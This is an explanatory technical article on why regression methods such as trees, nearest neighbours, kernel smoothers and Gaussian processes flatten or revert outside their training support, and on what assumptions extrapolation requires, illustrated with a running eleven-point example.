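# Why predictors flatten outside their training range, and what extrapolation requires

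## What disjoint support means, and why data alone cannot fix the prediction there

Extrapolation, in statistics and machine learning, is prediction at inputs outside the region that the training data came from. Doctors extrapolate when they use a drug trial on adults to choose a dose for infants, and forecasters do it when a heatwave exceeds every temperature on record. Many standard prediction methods flatten there. Some repeat the last output at the edge of the data (saturation), and others drift back to a default value, such as the average of all the training outputs (reversion). Some neural networks instead continue in a straight line. All of these continuations fit the training data equally well, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than those data.

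### Eleven points and a query

A training set has eleven points, x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, each with the output y = 2x. What is y at x = 15?

A predictor is a rule f that turns an input x into a guess f(x). A loss is a measure of how bad one guess is; for numbers the usual choice is the squared error, (guess − true output)². Training means choosing f so that the average loss over the training points, the training loss, is as small as possible:

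training loss of f = (1/n) × [loss at point 1 + loss at point 2 + ... + loss at point n]

People who use a predictor care about its average loss over the inputs that turn up in use, which statisticians call the risk. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that guarantees linking the average training loss to the risk typically require the test data to come from the same distribution as the training data.

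The support of that distribution is, roughly, the region of inputs to which it assigns any probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the exact definition: a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Suppose that the eleven inputs could have landed anywhere between 0 and 10 and happened to fall on the whole numbers. The support is then the whole interval from 0 to 10, which includes 4.5, although no training point sits there, but not 15. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as inference outside the support, and the word has that meaning here. If all the queries fall outside the support, say between 12 and 20, the training and test distributions have disjoint support.

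Now consider three functions. All of them equal 2x from 0 to 10, and they part ways after that:

- f continues as 2x, so f(15) = 30.
- g stays at 20 for every x above 10, so g(15) = 20.
- h turns round at 10 and comes down at the same rate, h(x) = 20 − 2(x − 10), so h(15) = 10.

Each of them passes through all eleven points and has a training loss of exactly zero. All three are continuous, and rounding off the corners just beyond x = 10 would make them smooth as well. Nor are they contrived. If x is hours worked and y is pay at a fixed rate, the answer is 30. If x is the number of minutes a tap has been running, at two litres a minute, into a twenty-litre bucket, the answer is 20. A hiker who walks away from camp at two kilometres an hour and turns back after ten hours is 10 kilometres from camp after fifteen. (Ten also happens to be the average of the eleven outputs, which is where a predictor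 that reverts to the training average would end up.)

### Three senses of "outside"

The input 15 is outside the training data in three senses. A query is beyond the sampled range if any of its coordinates is above the largest or below the smallest value of that coordinate in the sample. It is outside the convex hull if no weighted average of the training inputs (with nonnegative weights that sum to one) produces it; in a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It can also be outside the support of the training distribution. With one input variable, the first two senses are equivalent, but with more variables all three differ.

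*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the training and test supports are disjoint, although each coordinate taken alone covers its full range in training. The inputs lie in a square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and test inputs fill the other two, so the supports share only edges, which have probability zero. A test point can still lie inside the convex hull of the training inputs. For example, (0.2, 0.2) is halfway between two possible training inputs, (−0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.3).

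A test point can also lie outside the sampled range but inside the support. Engelke and colleagues study test points that are far more extreme than the training sample but still come from the same distribution. For example, if a river's yearly floods are independent draws from one distribution, next year's flood has a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding all of the previous fifty. More data can widen the sample's range and hull, but it doesn't change the distribution's support.

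Many authors instead define "extrapolation" by the convex hull of the data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the word only for points outside the hull that still lie in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space spanned by the data, and calls prediction at points outside that flat space "hyperpolation". In the best-known argument about the hull, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) concluded that a new point almost never falls inside it in more than about 100 dimensions.

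A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction. On a line there are only two directions to check, but a space with hundreds of coordinates has so many that a typical point lies furthest out in at least one. Balestriero and his co-authors rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

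Their measurements on images fit this. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they took more pixels into account, and became negligible long before they reached the full image. The share also fell quickly when they used features from inside a neural network instead of pixels. With 10 randomly selected features of a pretrained network, 90% of test images from the ImageNet photo collection were inside the hull, but with 20 features only 26% were, and with 30 only 1%. Even if images vary along only a few underlying factors, that does not help, because the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. For example, a one-dimensional curve needed exponentially many samples if it wound through many dimensions.

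This doesn't mean that image classifiers normally face disjoint support. In the theorem, the new point comes from the same distribution as the N earlier ones, so the training and test supports are identical. A new photograph outside the hull is still in a region where the training distribution puts probability. More sampling would bring training examples closer to it, and a held-out test set gives a fair measure of the average error on such photographs, but neither is true at x = 15, where the training distribution puts no probability.

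The hull criterion is also far stricter than the range criterion. Given 50,000 training points from a continuous distribution, a new point from the same distribution has a 2 in 50,001 chance of being the largest or the smallest in any one coordinate. With 100 coordinates, the chance that it falls outside the sampled range on at least one of them is therefore at most 0.4%, but in the ball of the theorem it is almost certainly outside the hull.

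A point can also be outside the hull and still close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reported that every test image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, is outside the training hull but not very far from it, at a distance of about 27% of the hull's diameter. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found most test points inside the hull there. That conflicts with the 1% figure above, perhaps because the networks and features differed. But Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded that hull membership is not the relevant criterion, and Balestriero and colleagues had already argued that it is a poor guide to performance. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still cites the hull argument as a motivation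 for methods of out-of-support prediction. This confuses being outside the hull with being outside the support. More data from the same distribution would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Why no sample size settles the answer

Let S be the training support, and let f and g be any two functions that agree everywhere on S but differ at some query point outside it. Every training input falls in S with probability one, so f and g make the same predictions on the training data and have the same training loss. This is true for any number of training points and any choice of loss. A training procedure can still favour f, perhaps because f has a shorter formula, but that preference comes from the design of the procedure.

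The conclusion extends from training losses to all learning methods. If the truth could be either f or g, and the training data are the same in both cases, any method returns the same guess p at the query. The distances from p to f's value and from p to g's value add up to at least the gap between the two values, so in one of the cases the error is at least half the gap. If the candidates at x = 15 are 30 and 10, every method is off by at least 10 in one case. Since g can take any value outside S, the worst-case error has no upper limit.

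Johansson and colleagues state the general principle that if two hypotheses are both consistent with the data and with every assumption made, but predict differently on the test inputs, the answer there is not identified. In their square, suppose the true label is 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The horizontal coordinate always has the opposite sign in the two training quarters, so the rule "1 when the horizontal coordinate is negative" makes no mistakes in training but is wrong every time in the test quarters. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives a simpler example, a classifier with zero training error that accepts every point between −10 and 0, where the training distribution has no mass.

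For any fixed sample, interpolation is also underdetermined. Infinitely many curves pass through the points at x = 4 and x = 5 and disagree at 4.5. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* makes this point and adds that people narrow the choice in both cases with constraints such as smoothness or a preference for simplicity. The difference appears as the sample grows. New points keep arriving between 4 and 5, and continuity is enough for them to eventually determine the function's value at 4.5 as closely as one likes. No points arrive beyond 10, where a continuous function could still take any value. Pfister and Bühlmann draw the same distinction, stating that conventional assumptions suffice inside the support but inference outside it needs additional ones.

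Narrowing the candidates to a short list of functions does not, in general, fix the prediction outside the training support. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers yes/no labels over infinitely many possible inputs. Given any three different labelling rules, at least two must agree at each input because there are only two labels, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training inputs come only from where that pair agrees, no sample can distinguish the two rules, even though the training support is infinite. The paper proves that some such training distribution exists for every list of three or more rules. Under that distribution, whatever the learning method and sample size, one of the rules on the list, if true, leaves the method with more than a fixed amount of error at least half the time. When the training distribution covers every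 input, a large enough sample is sufficient for any finite list.

This result is about the worst training region, and a different region or a different list of candidates can behave much better. If the candidates are all straight lines, for example, exact outputs at any two inputs identify the right one, because two different lines cross at most once. Yang and colleagues establish that the training support has to include places where the candidates differ, regardless of how many candidates are on the list.

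### Why reweighting the data cannot help

Statisticians usually correct for covariate shift, where different inputs become common but the relation between input and output stays the same, by reweighting the training points. Suppose that 80% of the training inputs are below 5 and 20% above, that in use the split is half and half, and that nothing changes within each group. They would give each low training point the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted training loss then matches, on average, the loss in use.

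In general, the weight is the density ratio, w(x) = (test density at x) / (training density at x). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the approach to work by Shimodaira in 2000. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states that the approach requires the test support to lie inside the training support.

With disjoint support, the condition fails completely. At x = 15, the ratio's denominator is zero. At the eleven training points, its numerator is zero, so each point gets weight 0 and the weighted training loss is 0 for every predictor, including one that returns a million at every input.

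Choosing better weights will not fix this. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines the ratio as a Radon–Nikodym derivative, a function w whose sum over any region A, weighted by training probability, equals the test probability of A. If A is the test support, its test probability is 1, but its training probability is 0, so the sum is 0 for every w. Therefore no such w exists. The paper's methods for unbounded ratios can handle very large weights, but they still require the ratio to exist.

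Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, analysed the intermediate case, where the training support covers only part of the test support. The weighted loss is then always smaller than the true risk, by exactly the loss on the uncovered part. In one pair of experiments, the test inputs filled four squares and the training inputs only the left two. Reweighting did well in one version and failed completely in the other. Their own method did well in both, but it used four labelled examples from the test distribution, one in each square. This is sensible if such examples are available, but it works by adding data from the uncovered region to the training set.

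The covariate shift assumption has a further weakness here. It says that the relation between input and output stays the same, but the training distribution fixes that relation only up to sets of inputs with probability zero. Chen and Xia prove that when the test support reaches beyond the training support, any average of the relation over the test inputs is therefore arbitrary. At x = 15, the assumption does not exclude 30, 20 or 10. To define a target, Pfister and Bühlmann posit a rule that assigns a distribution of outputs to every input, seen or unseen, and treat the training data as revealing only part of it.

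### What it would take

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has an answer, has only one, and that answer changes little when the data change little. These three conditions go back to Jacques Hadamard in 1902. Finding y at x = 15 from the eleven points is not well-posed, because more than one value of y is consistent with them.

A rule that selects one function makes the prediction unique, but the prediction can still be unstable. For example, exactly one polynomial of degree ten or less passes through eleven given points, so the rule could be to use that polynomial. With perfect data, it is 2x and predicts 30 at x = 15. If the measurement at x = 5 is 10.01 instead of 10, the prediction drops to about −3,754. When a least-squares line is fitted to the same data, the error changes its prediction at x = 15 by less than 0.001.

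Prediction outside the support therefore requires an extrapolation assumption, which is a stated restriction on the true function that ties its values outside the support to its values inside. Ideally, the assumption does not magnify small errors. The function's value at a query is identified if the training distribution and the assumption together leave only one possible value, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a range.

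Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions into three groups. Global parametric assumptions give the function one formula everywhere, with a few unknown numbers. If y = ax + b for all x, the eleven points determine a and b, and the answer is 30. Functional constraints extend a property such as monotonicity, periodicity or smoothness from the support to everywhere else. If y never decreases, the answer is 20 or more, which rules out the hiker but not the bucket. If y repeats every 11 units, the answer is the output at x = 4, which is 8. Bounds on the function's derivatives also give a range. Mechanistic assumptions describe how the outputs come about, through a physical law or a causal structure, for example that there is a bucket and it holds twenty litres. Many methods impose an unstated functional constraint. Using an ensemble of decision trees, for example, amounts to assuming that the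 function is constant beyond the data.

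## Trees, nearest neighbours and kernel smoothers: predictions built from averages of seen outputs

Decision trees are constant beyond the data because each of their predictions is an average of training outputs. Nearest-neighbour methods and kernel smoothers also predict with averages, and they flatten too. In all of these methods, the prediction at an input x has the form

f(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + ... + wₙyₙ

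where y₁, ..., yₙ are the training outputs. The weights depend on x, but none of them is ever negative, and they always sum to one.

These two properties bound the prediction. Let M be the largest training output. Since no output exceeds M and no weight is negative, f(x) is at most (w₁ + ... + wₙ) × M, which is M. The same argument shows that f(x) is at least the smallest training output. With the eleven points from x = 0 to x = 10 and y = 2x, no such method can predict more than 20 anywhere. If the true value at x = 15 is 30, the error there is at least 10, and neither different weights nor more points on the same line between x = 0 and x = 10 can reduce it below that.

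The bound allows the prediction to vary between 0 and 20, but it flattens because the weights stop changing once x is far enough out. A three-nearest-neighbours method gives weight 1/3 to each of the three closest training points. At x = 15 these are 8, 9 and 10, so the prediction is (16 + 18 + 20)/3 = 18. The same three points are the closest for every x above 8.5, so the prediction becomes constant at 18 before the training data end.

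A kernel smoother uses all the training points but gives more weight to closer ones. *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (Das and Politis, 2017) starts from the standard version, which gives each point a raw weight that depends on its distance from x divided by a bandwidth, then divides the raw weights by their total. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, a point at distance d has the raw weight exp(−d²/2). At x = 15 all the raw weights are tiny, but after division by their total, the point at 10 has 99.6% of the weight and the point at 9 has nearly all the rest, so the prediction is about 19.99. Further out, the nearest point's share approaches 100% and the prediction levels off at 20.

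A bandwidth of 10 instead gives about 11.9 at x = 15, close to the training average of 10, although this prediction also rises towards 20 as x increases. Some kernels are exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so if no training point is within that distance, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no prediction, which at least makes the lack of data visible.

### Trees and boosted trees

A regression tree is a series of yes/no tests on the inputs, such as "x is above 8.5". Training points with the same answers form a leaf. For a new input, the tree predicts the average output of the training points in the leaf it reaches. The thresholds lie between training inputs, so none is above the largest training input, 10. If the last threshold is 8.5, the last leaf holds the points at 9 and 10, and the tree predicts their average output, 19, at both x = 15 and x = 15,000.

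freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) shows this with 100 noisy points around the line y = 3 + 0.3x, for x from about 1 to 100. The last split of a single tree was at x = 84, and above it the tree predicted 31. A random forest and a boosted model also stayed at around 31 for inputs up to 150, where the line reaches 48. Linear regression continued upwards. With several input variables, a tree's prediction can still change when one of the other variables changes, but pushing a variable past its own last split has no further effect.

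A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. An average of averages is still a weighted average of training outputs, so the bound holds for forests. Boosting instead fits a small tree to the data, fits each later tree to the remaining errors, and predicts with the sum of all the trees. That sum can leave the range of the training outputs. For example, a boosted model might use trees with one split each and be trained on three points, (0, 0) with output 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with output 1. The first tree splits on the first input and predicts 1 when that input is 1, and 0.5 otherwise. The second tree splits on the second input and adds 0.5 when that input is 1. At (1, 1) the total is 1.5, above every training output, and further rounds bring it towards 2.

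But the total at (100, 100) is the same as at (1, 1). Each tree is constant past its last split, so the sum is constant past the furthest of those splits. In the running example, suppose one tree predicts 19 for x above 8.5 and a later tree adds 1 for x above 9.5. Their sum is 20 at every x above 9.5. Boosting can therefore predict outside the weighted-average bound, especially when it combines several inputs, but it can't continue a trend.

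*Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?* describes an example from drug discovery, in which models learned to predict a molecule's weight from its structure using 750 molecules with weights under 400. All the models did reasonably well on other molecules in that range, with correlations above 0.70. On 250 molecules with weights between 500 and 800, the boosted trees and a neural network predicted almost no weights above 400, and their predictions had no correlation with the true weights. A few predictions were slightly above 400, which is possible for boosted trees but not for a forest, because a forest averages training outputs. Linear regression on the same structural features as the trees successfully predicted higher weights. This makes sense because those features count fragments of the molecule, and a molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts.

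The post's own linear regression predicts values outside the range of its training set, so the post's general conclusion that a model can't do this is too strong. The weighted-average argument doesn't explain the neural network's result, because a neural network's output is not an average of training outputs.

Error bars may not reveal the problem. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating load of buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' 95% intervals contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of the test buildings. The intervals come from the same leaves as the predictions,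 so they also stay constant outside the training range. Some of the methods adjusted their intervals using held-out data, but those data came from the training region, where the trees were accurate.

Not every flat response is due to extrapolation. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, trained several kinds of model to predict ships' annual fuel use. In the standard engineering calculation, engine power rises with the cube of speed. The pure machine-learning models predicted total fuel use to within a few percent, but their predictions barely changed when the researchers altered the ships' speeds. Extrapolation accounted for only a modest part of this in the tree-based models, and neither it nor the other mechanisms they examined fully explained the flat response. The models with a flat response implied that slowing ships down cost more than it saved, while the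 engineering calculation implied the opposite.

### Why a straight line needs negative weights

To continue a trend, a method has to give some training outputs negative weight. Das and Politis explain this with two training points, x₁ < x₂. The line through them predicts

f(x) = ω y₁ + (1 − ω) y₂, where ω = (x₂ − x)/(x₂ − x₁)

Between the two points, ω is between 0 and 1 and the prediction is an ordinary weighted average. Beyond x₂, ω is negative. For the points at 9 and 10 and a query at 15, ω = −5, so the prediction is −5 × 18 + 6 × 20 = 30. The weights still sum to one, but lowering the output at 9 now raises the prediction at 15, because it makes the line steeper.

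Negative weights are also needed with more than two training points. Suppose that a method's weights depend only on the inputs, and that it predicts every straight line correctly. It must then be correct for the line y = x, so the weighted sum of the training inputs must equal the query. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, this sum stays between 0 and 10, so it cannot be 15. In higher dimensions, the same argument shows that nonnegative weights cannot reproduce every linear trend at a query outside the convex hull of the training inputs. The hull may still be a poor guide to whether a prediction will be accurate.

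Negative weights make the prediction more sensitive to noise. If each training output carries an independent error with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of the resulting error in the prediction is the square root of w₁² + ... + wₙ². This is never more than 1 for a weighted average with nonnegative weights. It can be much larger when big positive and negative weights offset each other. At x = 15, with the tree's splits held fixed, the figures are:

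| Method | Weights | Prediction | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 1/3 each on 8, 9 and 10 | 18 | 0.58 |
| Tree with 9 and 10 in the last leaf | 1/2 each on 9 and 10 | 19 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.996 on 10, 0.004 on 9 | 19.99 | 1.00 |
| Line through the last two points | 6 on 10, −5 on 9 | 30 | 7.81 |
| Least-squares line through all eleven | (xᵢ − 4)/11 on each xᵢ | 30 | 1.00 |

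The last row shows that spreading a line's weights over all eleven points removes most of the noise amplification, but the prediction then relies on the function being straight over the whole range of the data as well as beyond it.

Local linear regression fits a line around the query instead of taking an average, and gives more weight to training points close to the query. Das and Politis note that in the interior of evenly spaced data this typically gives nearly the same answer as the kernel smoother, and that its advantage appears at the edges and at gaps. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the local line at x = 15 is almost exactly the line through the last two points, so it predicts 30 but is nearly as sensitive to noise as that line.

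Negative weights cause another problem when estimating a probability, such as the probability that the output is below some threshold, because the estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. An earlier fix by Hansen replaced the negative weights with zeros and rescaled the rest. Das and Politis point out that in the two-point case this returns y₂, which here is 20. They propose correcting the estimated distribution afterwards, so that some of the negative weights can stay.

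### Trees with models in their leaves

Linear model trees, which date back to at least 1979, replace the average in each leaf with a regression. In the running example, a line through the points at 9 and 10 would make the last leaf predict 30 at x = 15. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) uses linear regression in the leaves of a forest, along with random split thresholds, so that the trend continues outside the data.

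A leaf often contains few points, and they can be very unevenly spread. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, fitted a tree with polynomial curves in its leaves to professors' salaries at 694 US colleges. In one leaf, two colleges essentially determined an upswing at the right-hand end of the curve. In another, two large public schools with many full professors but modest salaries produced a downturn. Deleting such points would be wrong because they are correct data, but extending the curves beyond them could give absurd salaries.

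Loh and his co-authors therefore tried four ways of truncating the predictions. Three limit the predicted value, for example to the range of outputs in the whole training set. The fourth moves any query outside the leaf's input range to the nearest point of that range, which makes the function constant from there on. Across 52 datasets, truncation seldom increased the error, and then by at most one or two percent. It helped considerably with the more flexible leaf models, such as cubic curves. In *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT*, Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2023) report that the predictions of two older model trees "exploded" on some datasets because test inputs lay outside the training range. PILOT, a newer model tree that fits lines, has safeguards similar to Loh's. It clamps each input to the range that its node covered in training, so at x = 15 it would evaluate its line at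 x = 10 and return 20.

These trees' predictions slope inside the training range but flatten beyond it. The evidence for truncating them this way comes mostly from test data that resemble the training data. Loh and colleagues split most of their datasets at random. They also proved that truncation does no harm in the limit of large samples when the true function is linear, but their proof assumes that test and training inputs come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, queries beyond the sampled range become rare or lie very close to it as the sample grows. Neither happens when the training and test inputs have disjoint support, and in the running example truncation adds 10 units of error at any sample size.

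Bayesian oblique trees take a more selective approach. In Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, each split tests a weighted combination of the inputs, with uncertain weights, and each leaf holds both the usual average and a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates its own uncertainty and typically drifts back to a default far from the data. The prediction in a leaf is

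(1 − g) × leaf average + g × Gaussian process prediction

Here g is close to 0 for a query near the centre of the leaf's training inputs and rises smoothly to 1 as the query moves away, over a distance that depends on the spread of those inputs. The tree therefore behaves like an ordinary one inside the data and uses the extrapolating model only outside it.

Andonovikj and colleagues tested this on a linear function of three inputs, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 1.3 and 2. The new tree had a substantially lower error than the same tree with constant leaves, and its reported uncertainty grew with distance. On 20 ordinary regression datasets, it was better on 14, worse on five and tied on one. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the new tree, because the researchers chose whichever of two versions of the Gaussian process had the lower error on the test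 data. The extrapolation test is also easy because the true function is linear. The new tree needs extra computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of points in a leaf, and relies on a distance measure that can be unreliable with many inputs or few points.

A flat line sometimes predicts better than a slope. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the three methods with the smallest prediction errors on the most severe shifts were all tree-based, with errors of about 18% of the target's range. Two neural-network methods, which can continue a trend, had errors of 36% and 39%. These averages cover seven datasets, two of which involved a change of regime instead of new input values. Still, a wrong slope adds more error the further it continues, and if we assume only a limit on how steep the function can be, a flat continuation can have the smallest worst-case error.

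### How people continue a curve

Psychologists have studied the same question in people. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked whether people who learn a relation between two quantities store a list of associations or work out a rule. They tested people outside the training range because the two possibilities are hard to tell apart inside it.

Each of 108 students completed 200 training trials. On each trial, the student saw a horizontal bar that represented the amount of an unknown substance, predicted the level of arousal it would cause by adjusting the length of another bar, and then saw the correct answer. The input scale ran from 0 to 100, but the training inputs were all between 30 and 70. A third of the students learned a straight line, y = 2.2x + 30. The others learned either an exponential curve that levels off or a quadratic curve that peaks in the middle,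 y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12. The students then answered 45 new questions without feedback, with inputs from 1 to 99. Of these inputs, 15 were inside the training range and 30 were outside it.

The simplest associative model responds to a new input with the output of the most similar training input. For the straight line, it would answer 184 for every input above 70, although the line reaches about 248 at 99. In a more refined version, the associative-learning model (ALM), a new input activates stored inputs according to their similarity, and the response is an average of outputs weighted by that activation. This is close to a kernel smoother, but ALM also spreads activation to neighbouring outputs, so it can go slightly beyond the training range. With the settings that best fitted the training data, it did not extrapolate at all, and even with much broader similarity it extrapolated far less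 than people did.

By the end of training, the students' average error was 2.4 units on a scale of 250, and on new inputs inside the range it was 3.2. Outside the range, most students gave answers well beyond the outputs they had seen, in the right direction but with systematic errors. On average, their answers were too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. This was clearest for the quadratic, whose training outputs were all between about 177 and 210 and whose true value is about 10 at inputs of both 1 and 99. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and their average answers fell to 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line continuing the curve's slope at 70 would reach 80 at 99.

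Five of the other students extrapolated only at the low end. The remaining two gave flat answers at both ends, repeating outputs from training much as a nearest-neighbour method would. These students' performance in training had not set them apart. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment, in which 24 students learned a quadratic relation between a growth hormone and plant height without being told that the pairs were related.

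DeLosh and his co-authors then added a linear rule to ALM to make a model called EXAM. EXAM learns the same kind of associations, but when it responds to a new input, it also retrieves the outputs of neighbouring training inputs, calculates the slope between them and continues along it. In the running example, it would start from the output at 10, which is 20, and add the slope of 2 five times, giving 20 + 5 × 2 = 30. This is the same calculation as the two-point line, which gives one of the two outputs a negative weight.

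ALM and EXAM fitted the training data equally well, with average errors of 1.07 for the straight line, 0.76 for the exponential and 1.07 for the quadratic. The researchers set the models' parameters using only training trials, so the questions outside the range tested the models' predictions. EXAM came closest to the students' overall pattern, including the overestimates for the curves. Models that learned a single formula did worse. A polynomial model continued the straight line and the quadratic perfectly, which the students did not. EXAM was weakest on the straight line. It matched the students less well at the low end, and it produced their underestimates only with settings under which it had not fully learned the outputs at the edges of the training range.

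## Gaussian processes and pretrained models: predictions that fall back on a prior

A Gaussian process starts with a prior guess about the whole function, and the data correct that guess mainly near the training points. Farther away, the prediction returns to the prior guess. Some large pretrained models work similarly, but they learn their prior guess from a huge number of training tasks, whereas the user supplies it for a Gaussian process.

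### How a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process treats the unknown values f(x) as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The user specifies that distribution with two functions. The prior mean m(x) is the best guess for f(x) before seeing any data. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and it determines how much learning one value changes the guess about the other.

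Suppose the prior mean is 10 everywhere and the only training point, at x = 10, has an output of 20, which is 10 above the prior mean. If the correlation between f(10) and f(x) is ρ, the new prediction for f(x) is 10 + ρ × 10, and its variance is the prior variance times (1 − ρ²). The prediction therefore rises by the full 10 when ρ is 1 and stays at the prior mean when ρ is 0.

With n training points, the posterior mean and variance (the ones after seeing the data) are

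mean at x = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance at x = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y − m lists the differences between the training outputs and the prior mean, k(x) lists the covariances between the query and each training point, K is the matrix of covariances among the training points, σ² is the variance of the output noise, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix inverse corrects for double counting, since neighbouring points carry much of the same information.

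The most common kernel depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The prior variance is s², and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two, 0.01 at three and 0.000004 at five. In the formula for the mean, (K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) is a fixed list of numbers, one per training point, so the correction depends on the query's position only through k(x). As x moves away from the data, every entry of k(x) shrinks toward zero, and so does the correction, so the predicted mean approaches m(x). The term subtracted in the variance formula also shrinks toward zero, so the variance approaches s².

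In the running example, suppose the prior mean is 10 (the average of the eleven outputs), the length scale is 1, and there is no noise. After s² cancels, the last training point has a coefficient of about 10.1. It adds 10.1 × 0.61 = 6.1 to the prediction at x = 11 but only 0.00004 at x = 15.

| x | Prediction | Variance, as a share of the prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 11 | 16.0 | 50% |
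| 12 | 11.4 | 97% |
| 13 | 10.1 | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 10.00004 | 100% |

The kernel smoother with the same Gaussian curve and width gave 19.99 at x = 15. It divides its tiny weights by their total so that they sum to 1, while a Gaussian process leaves them tiny. Here, that division alone is why the smoother saturates and the Gaussian process reverts to its prior.

The growing variance is a useful warning, but it levels off too. If we set the prior standard deviation to that of the eleven outputs, 6.3, the 95% range at x = 15 runs from −2.4 to 22.4. This range excludes 30, and it is no wider at x = 1,000.

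### The kernel decides how the function continues

With a longer length scale, the prediction still returns to the prior mean, but farther from the training data. With a length scale of 10, a prior standard deviation of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the prediction is 23.8 at x = 15, 13.4 at x = 30 and 10.1 at x = 45.

A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = a² + b²xx′, behaves differently because its covariances do not shrink with distance. It is equivalent to assuming that the function is the prior mean plus a straight line, with a normal prior on the line's intercept and slope. With prior standard deviations of 10 for the intercept and 1 for the slope, and the same noise as before, the prediction at x = 15 is 29.8. This is slightly low because the prior pulls the slope slightly towards zero. The standard deviation of the function keeps growing with distance, from about 1 at x = 15 to about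 9 at x = 100.

A periodic kernel makes the correlation depend on position within a cycle:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

Two inputs one period p apart have a correlation of 1. With p = 11, the query at 15 has the same covariances with the training points as the input 4 does, so the model predicts the output at 4, which is 8.

Real cycles drift, and often several overlap. Pfister and Bühlmann cite Wilson and Adams (2013) as an example of work that makes explicit assumptions about patterns. Wilson and Adams's spectral-mixture kernel is a sum of terms of the form

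w exp(−2π²vτ²) cos(2πμτ), where τ = x − x′

In each term, μ is a frequency, v sets the width of the band of frequencies around it, and w is the term's weight. The cosine raises the correlation again after each full cycle, and the exponential makes it fade over a distance of about 1/(2π√v). For monthly temperatures, a term with a 12-month period and a fading distance of ten years would repeat the seasons for a decade or two beyond the data before the prediction returned to the prior mean. When μ is zero, the cosine is always 1 and the term is the ordinary Gaussian kernel.

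The distance-based, linear and periodic kernels all fit the eleven points, but their predictions at x = 15 are about 10, 30 and 8. Choosing a kernel therefore means making an assumption about extrapolation, even when a user thinks of it as a technical setting. Choosing a prior mean does too. If m(x) were 2x instead of 10, even the kernel with a length scale of 1 would predict 30 at x = 15, because the prediction would return to the line 2x.

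People usually choose the kernel and its settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the training outputs. Andonovikj and colleagues fit the prior mean of each leaf's Gaussian process this way too, together with the kernel settings and the noise. The data then influence the continuation, but only through their behaviour inside the support. In the running example, the marginal likelihood would favour the linear kernel because that kernel spreads its probability over far fewer possible datasets. It would favour that kernel just as strongly if the points came from the bucket that fills up at x = 10.

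### Learning the prior from training tasks

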